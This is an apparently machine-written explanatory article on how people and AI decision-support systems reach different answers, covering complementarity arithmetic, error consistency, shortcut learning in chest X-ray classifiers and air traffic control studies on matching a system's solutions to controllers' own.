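# When a person and an AI solve the same task differently: raising, explaining and settling disagreement in joint decisions

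## What it means to solve the same task differently

A decision-support AI is a computer system that gives its own answer to a question a person has to decide. A radiologist looking for a collapsed lung may see such a system's reading next to the X-ray, and an air traffic controller may get a suggestion about which of two converging aircraft should turn. Usually the AI advises and the person decides. The person can accept the suggestion, ignore it, or use it to revise their own answer. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, study this arrangement and place it on a range from AI systems that decide alone to systems that only assist. A decision is joint if both a person and an AI contribute a judgement to it, whoever makes the final choice.

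There is usually more than one strategy for reaching an answer. A strategy consists of the evidence someone uses, the weight they give it and the steps they take. Divergence between a person and an AI is a difference in their strategies, while disagreement is a difference in their answers. Either can occur without the other, though everyday talk treats them as the same.

| | Same route | Different route (divergence) |
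|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Radiologist and AI both report a collapsed lung because the lung's edge has come away from the chest wall. | Both report a collapsed lung. The radiologist goes by the lung's edge, the AI by a chest drain visible in the picture. |
| **Different answer (disagreement)** | Doctor and AI reason from the same findings to the same next step in a cancer case, but the AI's final answer names a different step. | A radiologist calls a bone lesion a harmless cyst because of its margins. The AI calls it a metastasis because of the patient's age. |

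The top left case is invented; the other three build on published findings. The bone lesion case comes from *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, in which every version of the system tested proposed cancer for a 47-year-old woman who had a simple cyst with some bleeding. The system relied on the statistical rule that a middle-aged patient with a bone lesion probably has a metastasis, and gave too little weight to margins that looked fairly benign. A doctor who disagrees with it can therefore question how much weight it gave to the patient's age and the lesion's margins.

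A person and an AI can reason from the same evidence through the same steps and still give different answers if the last step, from reasoning to answer, fails. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), the models' reasoning contained the correct next step on 3% to 9% of the test items, mostly questions about cancer care, but their final answers did not follow it. *CLExEval* (2026), which used physicians' annotations of reasoning on 40 rare diagnostic cases, reports a 68.6% mismatch between reasoning and final answer. One of the models it tested was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old system, which may partly explain the high figure. In such cases the AI's answer is a slip rather than a rival opinion, and the doctor may be able to resolve the disagreement just by reading the reasoning.

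### Agreement that may be a coincidence

The top right cell is the troublesome one because its cases show no outward sign of a problem. The chest drain example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier for pneumothorax, a condition in which air between the lung and chest wall makes the lung collapse, and noticed that a great many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so its presence shows that a doctor has already found the problem.

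The group then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the positive cases had a drain, the good result on treated patients hid the poor one on untreated patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers gave higher confidence scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, which is a more direct sign that they relied partly on the drain.

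When a radiologist diagnoses a pneumothorax and such a classifier agrees, the strength of that evidence depends on the probability of a "yes" if the patient has a pneumothorax, divided by the probability of a "yes" if the patient does not. Among images that show a drain, a classifier that went by the drain alone would return "yes" equally often whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The ratio would be 1, and its agreement should leave her exactly as confident as before. The real classifier was not that crude, but its agreement on treated patients is weaker evidence than the headline accuracy suggests.

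Many support systems show the person a notice, or flag, when the AI disagrees with what they have decided or recorded. A flag triggered only by a difference in answers can't reveal this kind of divergence. When the radiologist and the classifier both report a pneumothorax, no flag appears and nobody finds out about the drain. No flag appears when both miss an untreated pneumothorax either. The second case is the dangerous one because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, untreated pneumothoraces are life-threatening while treated ones are usually benign.

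An AI's route to an answer is not necessarily bad because it is unfamiliar. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) compared ten radiologists with a set of neural networks on the same 720 breast-screening exams, blurred to varying degrees to remove fine detail. If removing some detail changed an answer, the radiologist or network had been using that detail. For soft tissue lesions, the networks relied heavily on fine detail that the radiologists ignored and the researchers judged spurious. For microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can signal cancer, the networks again used different detail from the radiologists, some of it outside the regions that the radiologists found most suspicious. The researchers could not tell whether this detail was noise or a new marker of disease.

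If the marker was real, agreement between the radiologist and the network would be stronger evidence than agreement between two radiologists who look at the same thing, because a mistake in one method need not recur in the other. The same cell of the table therefore includes some of the most reassuring agreements along with some of the least informative, and we can't tell them apart from the answers alone.

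Current language models print out their reasoning, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns against assuming that a coherent rationale describes how the model produced the answer. The rationale can also be flawed when the answer is correct. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), physicians checked GPT-4V's reasons on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, about as often as the physicians did without reference material, but its reasons were flawed in 35.5% of those correct answers, most often in the description of the image.

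In a later experiment, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and their descriptions of the missing images did not noticeably differ from descriptions of real ones. This proves that the wording of the test questions gives a great deal away, but not that the models ignore an image when they have one. Still, a doctor who reads "the scan shows a mass" cannot tell from that sentence whether the scan affected the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested medical models with the image changed as well as removed. For one model, 60.9% of the answers that came with a claim about the image stayed the same whatever the image was.

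### Where different strategies come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences to information and capability. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an image classifier has only the pixels. The AI can also have information that the person lacks, such as the laser distance readings used by a driving assistant. Even with the same information, a person and an AI may process it differently, partly because their experience differs. A model learns from the cases in its training data and from occasional updates, while a doctor keeps learning from case to case and also draws on what she knows from outside medicine.

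*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2023) makes finer distinctions and includes differences in how each side defines the task, as well as in input, internal processing and output. The definition of the task is easy to overlook. In the chest X-ray data, the label "pneumothorax" covered both treated and untreated patients, so the classifier learned to reproduce the label, whereas a radiologist wants above all to find the patient in danger.

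The deepest of the proposed contrasts is in generalisation, the step from particular examples to new cases. In *Aligning generalization between humans and machines*, which combines research on AI and on human thinking, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) argue that people form abstract concepts from a few examples, using common sense and causal models (ideas about what causes what). They contrast this with statistical machine learning, which extracts correlations from large amounts of data. It produces a probability distribution rather than a concept or a rule, and it tends to fail on cases too far from the training data, but it can handle volumes of data and complex patterns that people cannot. On this view, a model's reliance on the chest drain is typical of the method, because drains and pneumothoraces occur together and a correlation doesn't show which of them is the disease.

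How an AI reaches an answer can matter even when the answer is right. The chest drain classifier gave the right output for most treated patients, so anyone who waited for a disagreement before examining how it worked would not have examined it in any of those cases. This is a reason to question the practical conclusion of Ilievski and colleagues that an output matching human concepts is sufficient for effective teamwork. In their view, the process becomes important when the answers differ, as when an AI predicts tumour type 1 and the doctor diagnoses type 3.

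Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on learning who has long argued that people and artificial neural networks learn in much the same way, objects that the general contrast drawn by Ilievski and colleagues rests largely on a critique of traditional machine learning. For recent generative AI, he writes, the argument changes from "it can't" to "we don't know how it does it". He has a point, since Ilievski and colleagues concede that the generalisation abilities of large language models are only partly understood. In their summary they also list learning from a few examples as something statistical methods do not achieve, although elsewhere they credit language models with remarkable results at it.

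In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models still take different routes from people. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They asked three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, to state the rule as well as the solution. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in text form, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of the correct solutions from o3 and from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rested on a wrong rule or on one the designers had not intended, compared with about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the rule was to pick out the colour in the middle, and a human participant wrote exactly that. Claude's rule was to find the rarest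 values, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw pictures while the models got grids of numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules. They also didn't test any later models. The figures support a difference of degree, since most of the models' correct solutions used the intended rule.

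There is a more recent hint of this in medicine. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. On average, the models scored 23 percentage points lower for weighing rival diagnoses than for naming the right one. Newer models did better overall, but weighing the alternatives remained the weakest part for every model. A clinician who reaches the same diagnosis by ruling out the others has solved the case differently. The old contrast between people who reason about causes and machines that find correlations is therefore too simple for today's systems, but it is still unsafe to assume that an AI reached a right answer the way a person would expect.

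### When a difference makes the decision better

None of this is worth anyone's trouble unless decisions improve, and the standard here is complementarity: joint decisions that are better than those of the person alone and of the AI alone. If L stands for the average error, the condition is

L(joint) < min(L(person), L(AI)).

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this difference with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. So only the AI is right on 10 cases, only the person on 8, and both on 2.

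Suppose the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and can keep her own or adopt the AI's. A change from a wrong answer to a right one is a good switch, and a change from a right answer to a wrong one is a bad switch. She has ten opportunities for a good switch and eight for a bad one. If she always follows the AI, she makes all 18 switches and ends with 13 errors, as many as the AI. One good switch and no bad ones would leave her better off than she was alone, but complementarity requires at least three more good switches than bad. If she made every good switch and no bad ones, she would end with five errors.

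She cannot reach those last five if she only chooses between two finished answers. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that answers "no cancer", when the patient actually has a benign growth. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan affected the AI's answer, or the AI receives the patient's history, they may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had proposed. To do this, they need to share how they reached their answers as well as the answers themselves.

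Before the person and the AI start on any cases, someone has to check their error overlap, which is how much more often they go wrong on the same cases than their accuracies would produce by chance. Someone also has to choose the strategic conformance, which is how closely the AI's solutions and reasoning should match those of its individual user, and arrange for each to reach a judgement before seeing the other's. The next steps are to decide which disagreements to raise, explain in the person's own terms how the AI reached its answer, get the person to reconsider, settle any remaining disagreement, and measure whether the joint decisions improved.

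## Checking whether the difference can improve decisions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, say it is still an open question whether people and AI systems can reach complementarity on realistic tasks. But a hospital or an air traffic service can learn a good deal about a particular task before it builds anything. It needs a sample of cases with known answers, along with the person's unaided answers and the AI's answers. It then counts the cases that both got right, that only the person got right, that only the AI got right, and that neither got right.

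### One thousand cases

Suppose a person answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and an AI answers 85% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right equally often whether or not the person is. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 680 (0.80 × 0.85 × 1,000), only the person on 120, only the AI on 170, and neither on 30.

They disagree on 290 cases. When two answers to a yes/no question differ, exactly one is right, so someone who settled every disagreement correctly would get 680 + 290 = 970 answers right. No method of choosing between the two answers can do better than 97%.

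The AI alone gets 850 cases right, including 170 of the 290 on which the person disagrees with it. To beat the AI, the pair therefore has to settle more than 170 of those disagreements correctly, or about 59%. Tossing a coin would settle about 145 correctly and bring the total to 825. That is better than the person's 800 but worse than following the AI, so a hospital that compared the pair only with unaided doctors would count even coin tossing as a success.

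If the accuracies stay the same but the person and the AI are both wrong on 100 cases instead of 30, then both are right on 750, only the person on 50 and only the AI on 100. The ceiling falls to 90%, and the pair has to settle more than two-thirds of the 150 disagreements correctly to beat the AI. A pair that settles 70% correctly would get 883 cases right with independent errors, 33 more than the AI, but only 855 with 100 shared errors, five more than the AI.

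When a person and an AI are both wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so the error isn't flagged. This happens when the radiologist and the classifier both miss an untreated pneumothorax. A third judge who hears only disagreements never sees any of these 100 shared errors. If the question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and some of their shared errors will be flagged.

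The table also includes the two extremes, one where the person and the AI share no errors and one where the person gets wrong every case that the AI gets wrong.

| Shared errors | 0 | 30 (independent) | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 680 | 750 | 800 |
| Only the person right | 150 | 120 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 200 | 170 | 100 | 50 |
| Disagreements | 350 | 290 | 150 | 50 |
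| Ceiling | 100% | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| Break-even | 57% | 59% | 67% | 100% |
| Error consistency (κ) | −0.21 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

In the last column, the person is never right when the AI is wrong. Even a perfect choice between their answers would only match the AI's own score, so the project should stop unless the person and the AI can work together to produce answers that neither had alone.

### The break-even rule

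Let A be the number of cases that only the AI gets right and H the number that only the person gets right. On a yes/no question the pair beats the AI if it settles more than A of the A + H disagreements correctly, and beats the person if it settles more than H. Complementarity requires both, so

break-even = max(A, H) / (A + H).

Since A − H is the difference between the two scores and A + H is the number of disagreements, there is an equivalent form:

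break-even = 1/2 + (difference in accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate).

This gives a break-even of 59% (0.5 + 0.05/0.58) if the errors are independent and 67% (0.5 + 0.05/0.30) if 100 errors are shared. The pair's gain over its more accurate member is the disagreement rate multiplied by the difference between the share of disagreements it settles correctly and the break-even share. A pair that rarely disagrees can therefore gain little, however well it settles its disagreements. If the two differ greatly in accuracy, they have to settle their disagreements very well to gain anything.

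The sample has to be large enough to include enough disagreements, because only those cases count towards the break-even figure. A sample of 200 cases with independent errors would contain about 58 disagreements, and the 95% interval around a break-even figure of 59% would run from about 46% to 71%. With 1,000 cases, it would run from 53% to 64%.

### Error consistency

Two accurate judges will usually be right on the same cases, so a simple count of matching results says little about whether their errors are related. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in a paper that happens to share its main title, *Beyond Accuracy*, with the medical study mentioned earlier, correct for this using Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. They apply it to whether each answer was right or wrong and call the result error consistency:

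κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. If the person's accuracy is p and the AI's is a, the expected share is pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), which in the example is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. With independent errors, the observed share is also 0.71 and κ is 0. With 100 shared errors, the observed share is 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85, so κ is 0.14/0.29, or 0.48. A negative κ means that the two share fewer errors than they would by chance.

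Kappa measures how much errors overlap, not whether the strategies match. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not as proof of one, since different strategies can produce the same answers. They also advise showing the cases to each person in a different random order. Otherwise, people who tire towards the end will make errors on the same cases simply because they saw those cases last.

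Their own data come from object recognition. People saw altered pictures for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, and 16 standard image networks classified the same pictures. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, κ was 0.711. On such pictures, a person's answers would add more new information to a network's answers than another network's would. But the networks are old and the pictures artificial, and even in this study the difference between people and networks was smaller for silhouettes, so κ between a person and a current model could be higher and would need to be measured.

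A low κ is not enough either. A high ceiling is useful only if there is a way to tell whether the person or the AI is right when they disagree. An AI that answered by tossing a coin would have a κ of 0 with everyone. Paired with the 80% person, it would produce 500 disagreements and a ceiling of 90%. But its answers would contain no information about the case, so any improvement would come from the person taking a second look, which she could have done without the AI.

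One way is to find out which kinds of case each handles better. Donahue (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, describes a model in which the person and the algorithm each have an error rate for every kind of case, and the pair's error rate lies between theirs. Complementarity is easier to reach if these rates vary a lot and the two have different strengths. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 cases are routine and 500 unusual. The AI gets 95% of the routine cases and 75% of the unusual ones right, while the person gets 80% of each right, with independent errors within each kind. As before, both are right in 680 cases, only the person in 120, only the AI in 170, and neither in 30. But a fixed rule of following the AI on routine cases and the person on unusual ones now settles 195 of the 290 disagreements correctly (67%), without anyone examining them on their merits, and the pair gets 87.5%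 of all cases right.

In Donahue's model, the pair can beat the AI only if the person is better on some kinds of case, and on those cases adding the AI can't reduce the person's errors and may increase them. An average gain across all patients therefore can't also be a gain for every type of patient. A hospital that makes the four counts should make them separately for each group it cares about.

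### Complementarity potential

Hemmer and colleagues call the room for improvement "complementarity potential". It equals the average error of the more accurate of the two, which perfect joint decisions would remove. They divide it into an inherent part, which the weaker party could supply where its own answer is better, and a collaborative part, which requires a better answer than either gave. The "complementarity effect" is how much of this potential a real pair achieves.

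In the 1,000-case example, the potential for improvement is the AI's 150 errors. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, 120 of these are inherent and 30 are collaborative. If they share 100 errors, 50 are inherent and 100 are collaborative. The total is the same, but most of the potential is now collaborative, which is harder to realize because on a yes/no question the person and the AI would both have to abandon an answer they agree on.

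Hemmer and colleagues tested whether people can use a larger inherent part by asking 144 people to classify 15 distorted photographs. Each participant answered, saw the answer of one of two AI systems and then made a final choice. Both systems got four of the 15 wrong. The researchers trained one system in the usual way. They also trained the other, which they called complementary, on people's answers so that it would learn the pictures people find hard.

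| | Usual AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the person alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Error of the AI alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Inherent potential | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Share of inherent potential achieved | 58% | 89% |
| Error of the pair | 24.7% | 14.6% |

The averages imply a κ of about 0.6 for the usual AI and −0.3 for the complementary one, so with accuracy held constant, lower error overlap added about ten percentage points. The participants also lost about ten points with the complementary AI, largely because they rejected some of its correct answers, but they still did far better overall.

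The result is a less clear guide to which system to buy. The complementary AI had an error rate of 33.75% on the full test set, against 26.66% for the usual one, but the researchers picked the 15 photographs so that the two would make equally many errors on them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of overlap, but it doesn't show that this effect would have made up for the complementary AI's lower accuracy on the full set.

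### When the person does not know how good the AI is

All these calculations require known answers, which can be expensive to obtain. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments, but she has to run the experiments to find out how good the predictions were. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can safely use the predictions anyway.

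In the basic model, the scientist wants to estimate a true value θ, such as the size of an effect. Her estimate is H and the AI's is M, and each follows θ with some random error. She knows how accurate her own estimates are and can see how H and M vary together. She does not know how closely M follows θ, but she believes that the covariance of M and θ, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is at least some positive number δ. Many possible worlds fit what she knows, and she wants a rule that has a lower mean squared error than her own estimate in all of them.

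1. Scale H so that her best guess without the AI is simply H. Her remaining error is θ − H.
2. Let her add a multiple b of the AI's estimate, which makes the joint answer H + bM. Her mean squared error changes by b²Var(M) − 2b Cov(θ − H, M). A small positive b therefore helps if M tends to be high when H is too low.
3. The covariance in that expression equals n × Cov(θ, M) − S. Here n is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise, and S is the covariance between her errors and the AI's.
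4. If S is zero or negative, subtracting it cannot make the result smaller, so the covariance is at least nδ in every possible world. By choosing b = nδ/Var(M), she reduces her mean squared error by at least (nδ)²/Var(M).

If her errors and the AI's are positively correlated, S reduces her gain from adding some of M. Let γ be the highest value that S could take. She can be sure of a gain only if γ is less than nδ, and the guaranteed gain shrinks to (nδ − γ)²/Var(M). Suppose that θ and M each have a variance of 1, half the variation in her estimates is noise, and δ is 0.4. Her own mean squared error is then 0.5. If S is at most zero, she can be sure of reducing that error by at least 0.04. If S could be as high as 0.1, the guaranteed reduction falls to 0.01, and if it could be as high as 0.2, there is no guaranteed reduction.

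With a more accurate person, even less shared error is enough to remove the guarantee. If only a fifth of the variation in her estimates were noise, the guarantee would disappear at 0.08. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move from complementarity towards automation, because when errors are positively correlated, the case for using the AI depends on the person's inaccuracy.

If she knew exactly how M was related to θ, the problem would mostly go away, because M would only need to contain some information that H lacked. Even if that information was misleading at face value, she could correct for it. Shared errors are so harmful when she is uncertain about the relationship because she can't tell whether the part of M that is new to her should move her estimate up or down.

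Byun and Wilder construct a cautious rule for yes/no decisions, such as whether to run an experiment. The scientist keeps her own decision unless the AI's estimate shifts the probabilities so far that reversing her decision would be right in every possible world. If S is at most zero, this rule never does worse on average than her own decisions. But all their guarantees are relative to the person alone, and complementarity also requires the pair to do better than the AI alone.

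Most of the real forecasts they examined were difficult cases. The correlation between people's errors and GPT-5-mini's was 0.216 for 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between experts' errors and GPT-5's was 0.963 for 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about events and data series.

The ForecastBench figure looks too high to take at face value. The experts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and the model 0.451, although answering 50% to every question would give an error of 0.25 or less. Telling GPT-5 to give a deliberately unreasonable forecast more than halved its error, which would be strange on a sound set of questions. Yes-or-no outcomes also create some correlation automatically. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both miss by 70 points, whatever their reasons. The survey experiments are better evidence,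 and the overlap in them was modest.

The gain from adding AI was modest there too. Correcting people's forecasts for their typical exaggeration or caution, without any AI, roughly halved the mean squared error, from 0.0104 to 0.00524. Adding the model's forecasts to the corrected ones reduced it by about another 3%, to 0.00510. A team with records of past forecasts should probably try the correction first.

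Byun and Wilder also tried to obtain different errors by changing the instructions, such as by telling the model to predict and offset people's mistakes or to reason differently from them. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned the correlation negative. In that case, they told the model to go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters on the survey experiments. This made the model's own forecasts worse and the combined forecasts slightly better, at 0.00490. They conclude that developers may have to train models for complementary errors, as Hemmer and colleagues did with their image classifier.

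A check on one topic may not hold for another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for combining people's and the model's forecasts on all topics but one, then applied them to the topic left out. For studies of attitudes to immigration, the error was about six times as high as with weights fitted to that topic, while for several other topics it hardly changed. These figures are rough, since the 43 studies were spread over ten topics, but they are still a good reason to take the sample from the cases on which the pair will actually work.

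### When the AI is much stronger

Suppose a new model raises the AI's accuracy from 85% to 97% while the person stays at 80%. With independent errors, both are right on 776 of the 1,000 cases, only the person on 24, only the AI on 194, and neither on 6. The ceiling is 99.4%, but the break-even figure is now 194/218, or 89%. A pair that settled 85% of its disagreements correctly would have done much better than the old AI alone, but would get about nine more cases wrong than the new AI alone. If the AI were 99% accurate, the break-even figure would be 96%.

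If errors are independent, the pair beats the AI alone only when its odds of settling a disagreement correctly exceed the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. This break-even figure therefore rises fast as the AI improves. When the AI is right 85% of the time and the person 80%, their odds are 5.7 and 4, so the pair needs odds of 1.4 to 1. When the AI is right 97% of the time, its odds are 32, and the pair needs 8 to 1, or about 89%. Shared errors raise the figure further. If the person makes 20 of the AI's 30 errors too, she can correct only ten, and the break-even figure is 95%.

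The person can still be useful, but someone has to find the few cases on which she is right and the AI is wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior reports that adding people's decisions to teams of machines improved object recognition even where the machines were better on average. For this to work, it says, people and machines must make different mistakes, and both must be more confident when they are more likely to be right. Suppose the 97% AI marks 100 of 1,000 cases as uncertain and is right on 75 of them, while the person would be right on 80. Giving her just those 100 cases raises the number of correct answers from 970 to 975. The gain is small, but she only has to look at 100 cases instead of 1,000.

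She may also know something the AI doesn't. In another experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people estimated house prices with the help of a model whose average error was $163,080. People who had the same data as the model had an average error of $251,282 on their own and $160,095 with its help, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the model alone. Other participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have. Their average error was $200,510 on their own, still well above the model's, but $148,009 with its help, a clear improvement on the model alone. The photograph increased the inherent potential from $42,995 to $61,970, and people used 45% of it instead of 34%. Someone working with a much stronger AI may therefore gain more from access to evidence the AI lacks than from further practice at the task.

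## Choosing whether the AI should work the way the person does

An AI that copied its user perfectly would never disagree with her, so it could not correct her mistakes. An AI that works differently can correct them, but only if she accepts its advice, and she may be readier to accept advice that resembles her own work. Anyone who builds or buys a support system therefore has to choose its strategic conformance, which is how closely its way of solving a task matches the user's. A closer match may make the advice more welcome but less useful.

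The idea of matching a machine's way of solving problems to the person's comes from air traffic control, where controllers' reluctance to use automated advice has held up several systems. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, attributes part of this reluctance to a mismatch between how controllers and computers solve problems. Suppose two aircraft are approaching the same point at right angles. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. Many controllers ignore this and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, because that solution needs little monitoring afterwards. Others turn both slightly, which shares the detour between them. A program that minimises fuel use might choose another solution. All of these solutions can be safe, so a controller and a program may disagree without either being wrong.

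### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Researchers in the European MUFASA project wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that worked exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers recorded controllers' solutions and replayed them as if they came from automation.

Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, including three trainees near the end of their training. In the first week they worked through two-minute simulated scenarios, each with one planned conflict, meaning two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The researchers repeated each scenario in four versions, rotating the map and renaming the waypoints so that nobody would recognise it. Two weeks later the controllers faced the same conflicts again, with suggested solutions on the screen. Half the suggestions were the controller's own earlier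 solution. The rest came from a colleague who had chosen a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction of turn. Every suggestion solved the conflict, and the controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. They said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standardised rating) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
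| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, but familiarity may not explain the whole effect. The geometry of the conflicts made some solutions more efficient than others, and Westin later found that most controllers agree on the basic solution when a conflict favours one. A colleague's contrasting solution may therefore sometimes have been less efficient, which would be a good reason to reject it.

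Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, although the researchers had not made the suggestions better for the busy ones. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate what they accepted. Several said in interviews that under a heavy workload they tended to react to the display and cut short their own assessment.

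### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25%, which surprised the researchers more than any other result. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, gives the count as 61, still nearly a quarter. The follow-up studies looked at three possible explanations: the controllers were inconsistent from one week to the next, they distrusted advice from a machine, or they could not see from the display why the solution made sense.

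Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 controllers, nine of them trainees, solve the same right-angle conflict four times. Ten were consistent all four times in at least one respect, such as which aircraft they moved, but only three always moved the same aircraft and turned it right. Across the manual solutions from all his experiments, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad decisions, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but inconsistent about details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how much.

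The MUFASA replays reproduced those details, so some of the "own" solutions were probably not what the controller would have done the second time. A system that imitates its user would do better to copy her broad decisions and leave the details open.

The evidence on distrust of machines is much weaker. Five experienced controllers received suggestions labelled as coming from either another controller or automation. They accepted 19 of the 20, so there were too few rejections to show whether the label mattered. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as automation. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, and two of the five said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

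### Trainees, and a system that learned

In the study of the display, nine Swedish trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 based on someone else's (66.7%). The difference of two suggestions was not significant. An effect as large as the one in MUFASA would have produced a difference of only about three, so the study was too small to confirm or refute that earlier result. Trainees may also have less settled habits for a system to imitate.

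The researchers compared a display of the safe headings at an aircraft's current speed with a fuller one that also showed the safe headings at other speeds. They expected conformance to matter less with the fuller display, because trainees would understand unfamiliar suggestions better. It mattered no less, and the trainees accepted 72.2% of suggestions with either display. However, they tended to solve more conflicts by changing speed when they used the fuller display. The suggestions came from solutions the trainees had produced with the simpler display, so some may no longer have matched how they worked. A person's strategy depends partly on her tools, so a new support system can change the habits its designers meant to copy.

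The MAHALO project used machine learning instead of simple replays. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received three kinds of suggestions. Some matched their own preferences, some matched the whole group's, and some came from a program that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours. The researchers also varied transparency by showing the suggested heading alone, with a diagram of the safe headings, or with the diagram and a written explanation.

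Conformance affected whether controllers accepted a suggestion, how far they agreed with it, how similar they thought it was to their own solution and how they resolved the conflict. Their response to the optimised suggestions depended particularly on the distance these would leave between the aircraft, and was more positive when that distance was close to the margin they preferred. An AI might therefore gain acceptance by matching its user on one point she cares about, such as the safety margin, while choosing its own way to achieve it.

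MAHALO also showed how hard it is to build a personal model. Thirty-six solved conflicts were too few to train a reliable model for each controller, so the researchers built the personal suggestions from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. In an earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues review, researchers did train a separate neural network for each of 12 novices. These personal networks outperformed networks trained on the group's combined data. They predicted consistent people's solutions better than inconsistent people's, since a system can't learn a strategy that its user doesn't have.

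### Acceptance and decision quality

MUFASA and its follow-ups are reasonable evidence that experienced controllers more readily accept solutions like their own, at least in short simulations. They provide little evidence on whether conformance improves decisions. In MUFASA and in the studies with five controllers and nine trainees, every suggestion solved the conflict, so no controller could accept an unsafe one. A test of decision quality would need to include some bad suggestions and count how often controllers accepted those too.

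Westin expects the benefit of a conformal system to come from its user's willingness to use it, not from its finding better solutions than she would. He warns that conformance can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. If a controller's habitual solution is poor, a system that imitates it will make that solution easier to accept.

### Why a single model may not be enough

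The experiments with controllers treat conformance as a property of the whole system. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose varying it from case to case. They start with a simple rule for how a person uses an AI's advice:

1. If her confidence in her own answer is above a certain threshold, she keeps it.
2. If her confidence is at or below the threshold, she adopts the AI's answer with probability r and otherwise keeps her own.
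3. The probability r is 1 minus the share of her confident cases on which the AI disagrees with her.

When the AI contradicts a person on a case she is sure about, she doesn't change her decision, but she becomes less likely to listen to the AI when she is unsure. Amin and colleagues base this on earlier experiments in which people's trust depended heavily on whether the AI agreed with them when they felt confident.

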